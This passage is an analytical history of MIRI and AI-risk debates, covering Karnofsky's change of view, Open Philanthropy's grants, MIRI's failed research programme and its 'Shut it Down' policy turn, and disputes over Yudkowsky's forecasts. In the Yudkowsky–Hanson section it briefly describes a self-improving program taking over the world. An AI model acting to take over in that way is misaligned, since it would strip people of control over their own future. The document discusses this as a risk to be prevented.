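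This disagreement matters for the claim about the organisation. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". But if other researchers would take up the problem once somebody explained it clearly, a small institute could help by publicising it and would not need to do the research itself.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

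In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote on Open Philanthropy's blog that he now took the danger from AI much more seriously. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. He explained the change at length in a separate Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

His main reason concerned why experts had ignored the institute. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important must have a community of experts, and that they ignored the institute because they had strong arguments against it. He had guessed that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked on AI, and learned that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject, or feared looking unserious if they discussed it, but did not necessarily have concrete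 reasons for dismissing it.

The release of *Superintelligence* then served as an unplanned test for Karnofsky. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", or difficulty in giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field specialised in the question, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

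Yudkowsky had given XiXiDu much the same explanation in 2010, when he said that scientists had little reason to work through an outsider's long arguments. Karnofsky's experience supports that explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the arguments are correct. Researchers who thought the subject foolish were unlikely to attend a weekend conference about it, and Karnofsky noted that the open letter issued afterwards was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's book.

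He had other reasons too. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, made programs much harder to inspect than he had expected. Conversations with MIRI's staff, such as the one in its *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), convinced him that the staff seldom relied on tiny probabilities and usually tried to show that their main scenarios were at least 1 or 10 per cent likely.

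Karnofsky had also become less insistent on feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see the result and adjust. He had read more history and was surprised at how often scientists and philosophers had reached correct conclusions by reasoning from a few facts. His best example was Jeremy Bentham, who used simple arguments to defend equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people accepted either. This is weak evidence for trusting such reasoning, because we mostly remember the thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky replied that many of them had been right on several unrelated subjects, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although being right more than once also makes a thinker more likely to become famous.

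He considered whether his friends had influenced him, since he now shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had challenged him about small probabilities in 2010. He thought their influence was relatively minor.

Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had improved since 2012 and had dealt with some of his criticisms, which implies that those criticisms had been fair. He did not say that he had been wrong about the organisation, and he still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw. He added that people with little time to investigate could reasonably keep giving to GiveWell's recommended charities.

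He also did not think he should have been quicker to change his mind, because he had understood the arguments in 2012 and only new observations had persuaded him. This is a reasonable defence of his views on machine learning, which advanced a great deal in those years. It is less convincing as a defence of his views on the experts. Asking AI researchers in 2012 whether they had considered the argument would have taken little effort, and XiXiDu had started writing to them the year before without a foundation's support.

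### Open Philanthropy's grants

By 2016 Open Philanthropy regarded the danger from AI as an outstanding cause, so its grants to MIRI show how a funder that agreed the cause was important judged the organisation. Before the first grant, MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and consulted four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

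All five papers belonged to MIRI's "Agent Foundations" programme, on questions such as how a machine should reason about programs like itself. Reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. More tentatively, Open Philanthropy judged that the programme had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other research it might fund.

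MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a poor review is hardly evidence against the research, and outsiders need some other way to judge it. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That may be because he understood it best, or because people who like such work are more likely to spend years on it.

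Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have covered most of what MIRI needed to grow. It gave $500,000 instead. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far, and three larger ones followed.

| Year | Amount | Period | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong reservations about the research, but the assessment might be wrong, and MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early |
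| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | An outstanding researcher had praised one result; the advisers' views as a whole still left it sceptical |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Made through a committee that supported work in effective altruism |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same advantages and drawbacks as before; the committee's combined judgments set the amount |

The four grants came to about $14.6 million. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. In 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year.

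Open Philanthropy's funding grew only partly because its confidence in MIRI did. The result that drew praise in 2017 was "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Because of that review, Open Philanthropy thought it much better established that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also gave more because it had by then made several other grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. In 2020, Open Philanthropy reported no major change in its view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses.

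The grants therefore support a modest version of the claim about the organisation's importance. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was worth funding for its early warnings, its unusual approach and the researchers it had inspired, but did not think it was doing the best research available.

It also gave some support to multifoliaterose's 2010 complaint. Open Philanthropy believed that how MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers knew far more AI researchers than multifoliaterose did, and had no obvious reason to embarrass an organisation they were about to fund. They also credited MIRI with writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. Like multifoliaterose and Shulman, they could not measure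 how many people MIRI had attracted and how many it had put off.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a new programme that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on it, eight months after the largest grant was announced. Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

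The programme's failure does not by itself show that it was a bad bet. A project with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem that could kill everyone may be well worth trying, even though it will probably fail. Admitting the failure also reflects well on the organisation, since Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that it lacked ways to find out when it was failing. But the donors who gave in 2010 because Yudkowsky's team might produce a theory of Friendly AI had not received one ten years later.

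The institute looks more successful if judged by the communities it built. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update describes its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking, and Muehlhauser had given a similar account in 2013. If that was the aim, critics who counted papers on Friendly AI were measuring the wrong thing. But during those years the staff also talked of building a superhuman machine themselves, and Karnofsky later recalled that they seemed to think they might build one well before any other group.

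By 2023 MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. It made policy and public communication its main priorities and called for an international agreement to stop progress towards machines smarter than people. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* stated the aim as "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted the major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI everywhere.

Critics had once recommended something close to this. Hibbard had accused the institute of neglecting politics, and Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that stopping reckless developers would make more sense than writing a theory for them. Muehlhauser had replied that governments would find it very hard to enforce a ban. In 2024 MIRI still thought enforcement would be difficult and that such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan that it knew of was even less likely to work.

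Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff at the institute, disagreed. She wrote that MIRI had more to offer through research, including technical arguments aimed at regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. One reader of the update thought that only ten to twenty people had ever worked out original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If this is right, MIRI's failure is stronger evidence against one set of ideas than against the problem being solvable. That would leave more hope for a solution, but it would also mean that MIRI had not supplied the right ideas, as it had set out to do.

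Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it kept stressing how hard the problem was and researchers then seemed to make progress. Someone replied that if the progress was real, people should trust MIRI less on other questions and trust the groups that had predicted better. Karnofsky had wanted the institute to accept this kind of test.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with examples from Yudkowsky's past, a more direct test than the 2010 comparison with others who had thought they were saving the world.

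Two of the examples were clear failures. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about twenty, guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The nanotechnology date and the likeliest AI dates had passed by the end of 2010, so donors reading the LessWrong dispute could soon have judged him by both forecasts.

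A third example was the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself until it took over the world. Garfinkel argued that the importance of data and computing power fitted Hanson's side better. He conceded that Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write out common knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

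Garfinkel's other examples were arguments that he thought Yudkowsky had overrated. One example was "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected value on some scale. Yudkowsky had used such arguments to introduce the danger from AI, but critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, thought that they implied little about how real machines would behave.

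Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. This is a serious limitation, because a critic could list twenty failures even for someone who got eighty of a hundred bold predictions right.

After a long discussion in the comments, he corrected the post. He admitted that he had not properly defended his main conclusion, because he had hardly weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in inventing the arguments. He said he should have explained how he chose the examples. He would also have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments, or dropped it, because readers had shown him a more favourable interpretation. He now claimed only that the arguments of the 2000s had not justified great confidence in a sudden takeoff, and clarified that he was not claiming a consensus against the idea.

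Garfinkel still thought the record showed a strong tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. He answered that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years of their working lives trying to prevent it.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's advice. He argued that people who make no bold claims have no failures to list, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" to a new field. He thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his general outlook a good deal of weight.

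Ngo illustrated this with a calculation. Suppose the value of a project depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few central claims, to which he gives a 90 per cent chance and other researchers give 10. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent and gives it 30 per cent of the weight arrives at

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would with the other researchers' 10 per cent. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision in such an uncertain field.

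Shah disagreed, because some decisions depend heavily on the exact estimate. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, which he took to be Yudkowsky's view, preventing extinction by an engineered disease matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, it matters in more than half. Ngo objected that Shah had taken one estimate from Yudkowsky's outlook without considering what else the outlook implied, such as that money could achieve little. This is a fair objection to borrowing one number, but Shah's example shows why overconfidence is harmful near certainty. A seemingly small increase in the estimate of doom, from 90 to 99.99 per cent, makes the estimated chance of survival a thousand times smaller.

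Garfinkel and Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original. Garfinkel denied that this made Yudkowsky's probabilities reliable, pointing out that the first person to take a theory seriously may have done so by being too confident too early. Their agreement only partly supports the claim that Yudkowsky was indispensable, which also depends on how long others would have taken to reach the same ideas. Open Philanthropy said MIRI was early and prominent in drawing attention to the dangers of advanced AI, but not the first to discuss them.

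### The cause becomes respectable

In 2010 GiveWell regretted that many people laughed at the subject of risk from AI. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, along with hundreds of AI scientists and public figures. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Anthropic's head, Amodei, had told Yudkowsky ten years earlier that one of his main examples of how AI might go wrong seemed implausible. Also in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

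The statement supports a weaker claim than the institute's. Its signatories placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas the institute had argued that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than anything else. A person could sign without accepting Bostrom's calculations about the distant future, because even a small chance that everyone now alive will die is reason enough to make preventing it a global priority. Ranking AI above pandemics would also require an estimate of the risk from pandemics.

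People who take the danger seriously still disagree widely about its size. In 2022 Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, while Yudkowsky thought disaster almost certain. MIRI's researchers also disagreed about timing. When the institute polled most of them in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for the arrival of general AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, but one expected it to take 52. Garfinkel warned that even an average of thoughtful people's estimates may be too high, because those who find the danger convincing are more likely to study it. LessWrong users had made the same point about the institute in 2010.

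Some critics regard AI companies' talk of extinction as self-promotion, because it implies that their products are very powerful. This is a good reason to discount what the companies' heads say, although such talk also invites regulation. Self-promotion is less likely to explain why academics with nothing to sell signed. MIRI thought that public statements by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, had done much to change opinion.

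Public interest did not grow steadily after that, and by March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy thought people had moved on. This is only weak evidence against the danger, because people also get used to real risks, such as nuclear weapons.

The change in expert opinion is good evidence that the institute noticed a serious problem early. Suppose, for illustration, that such widespread worry among experts is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who had given the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real should then raise that to about 31 per cent. The change is much weaker evidence of the institute's own importance, because the experts might have become worried without it. MIRI itself gave OpenAI's release of ChatGPT as a reason for the new interest in 2023.

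Nobody can yet check the forecast of extinction. If humanity survives, people will be able to argue either that the danger was small or that the warnings worked. An easier question is whether Yudkowsky's confidence was justified in the early 2010s, when by his own later account he put the probability of doom at around 50 per cent. The answer depends on what he knew at the time. Garfinkel thought the arguments still had important gaps, partly because they relied so heavily on a sudden takeoff. Hinton's warning in 2023 could not have helped a donor decide in 2010 whether to believe Yudkowsky.
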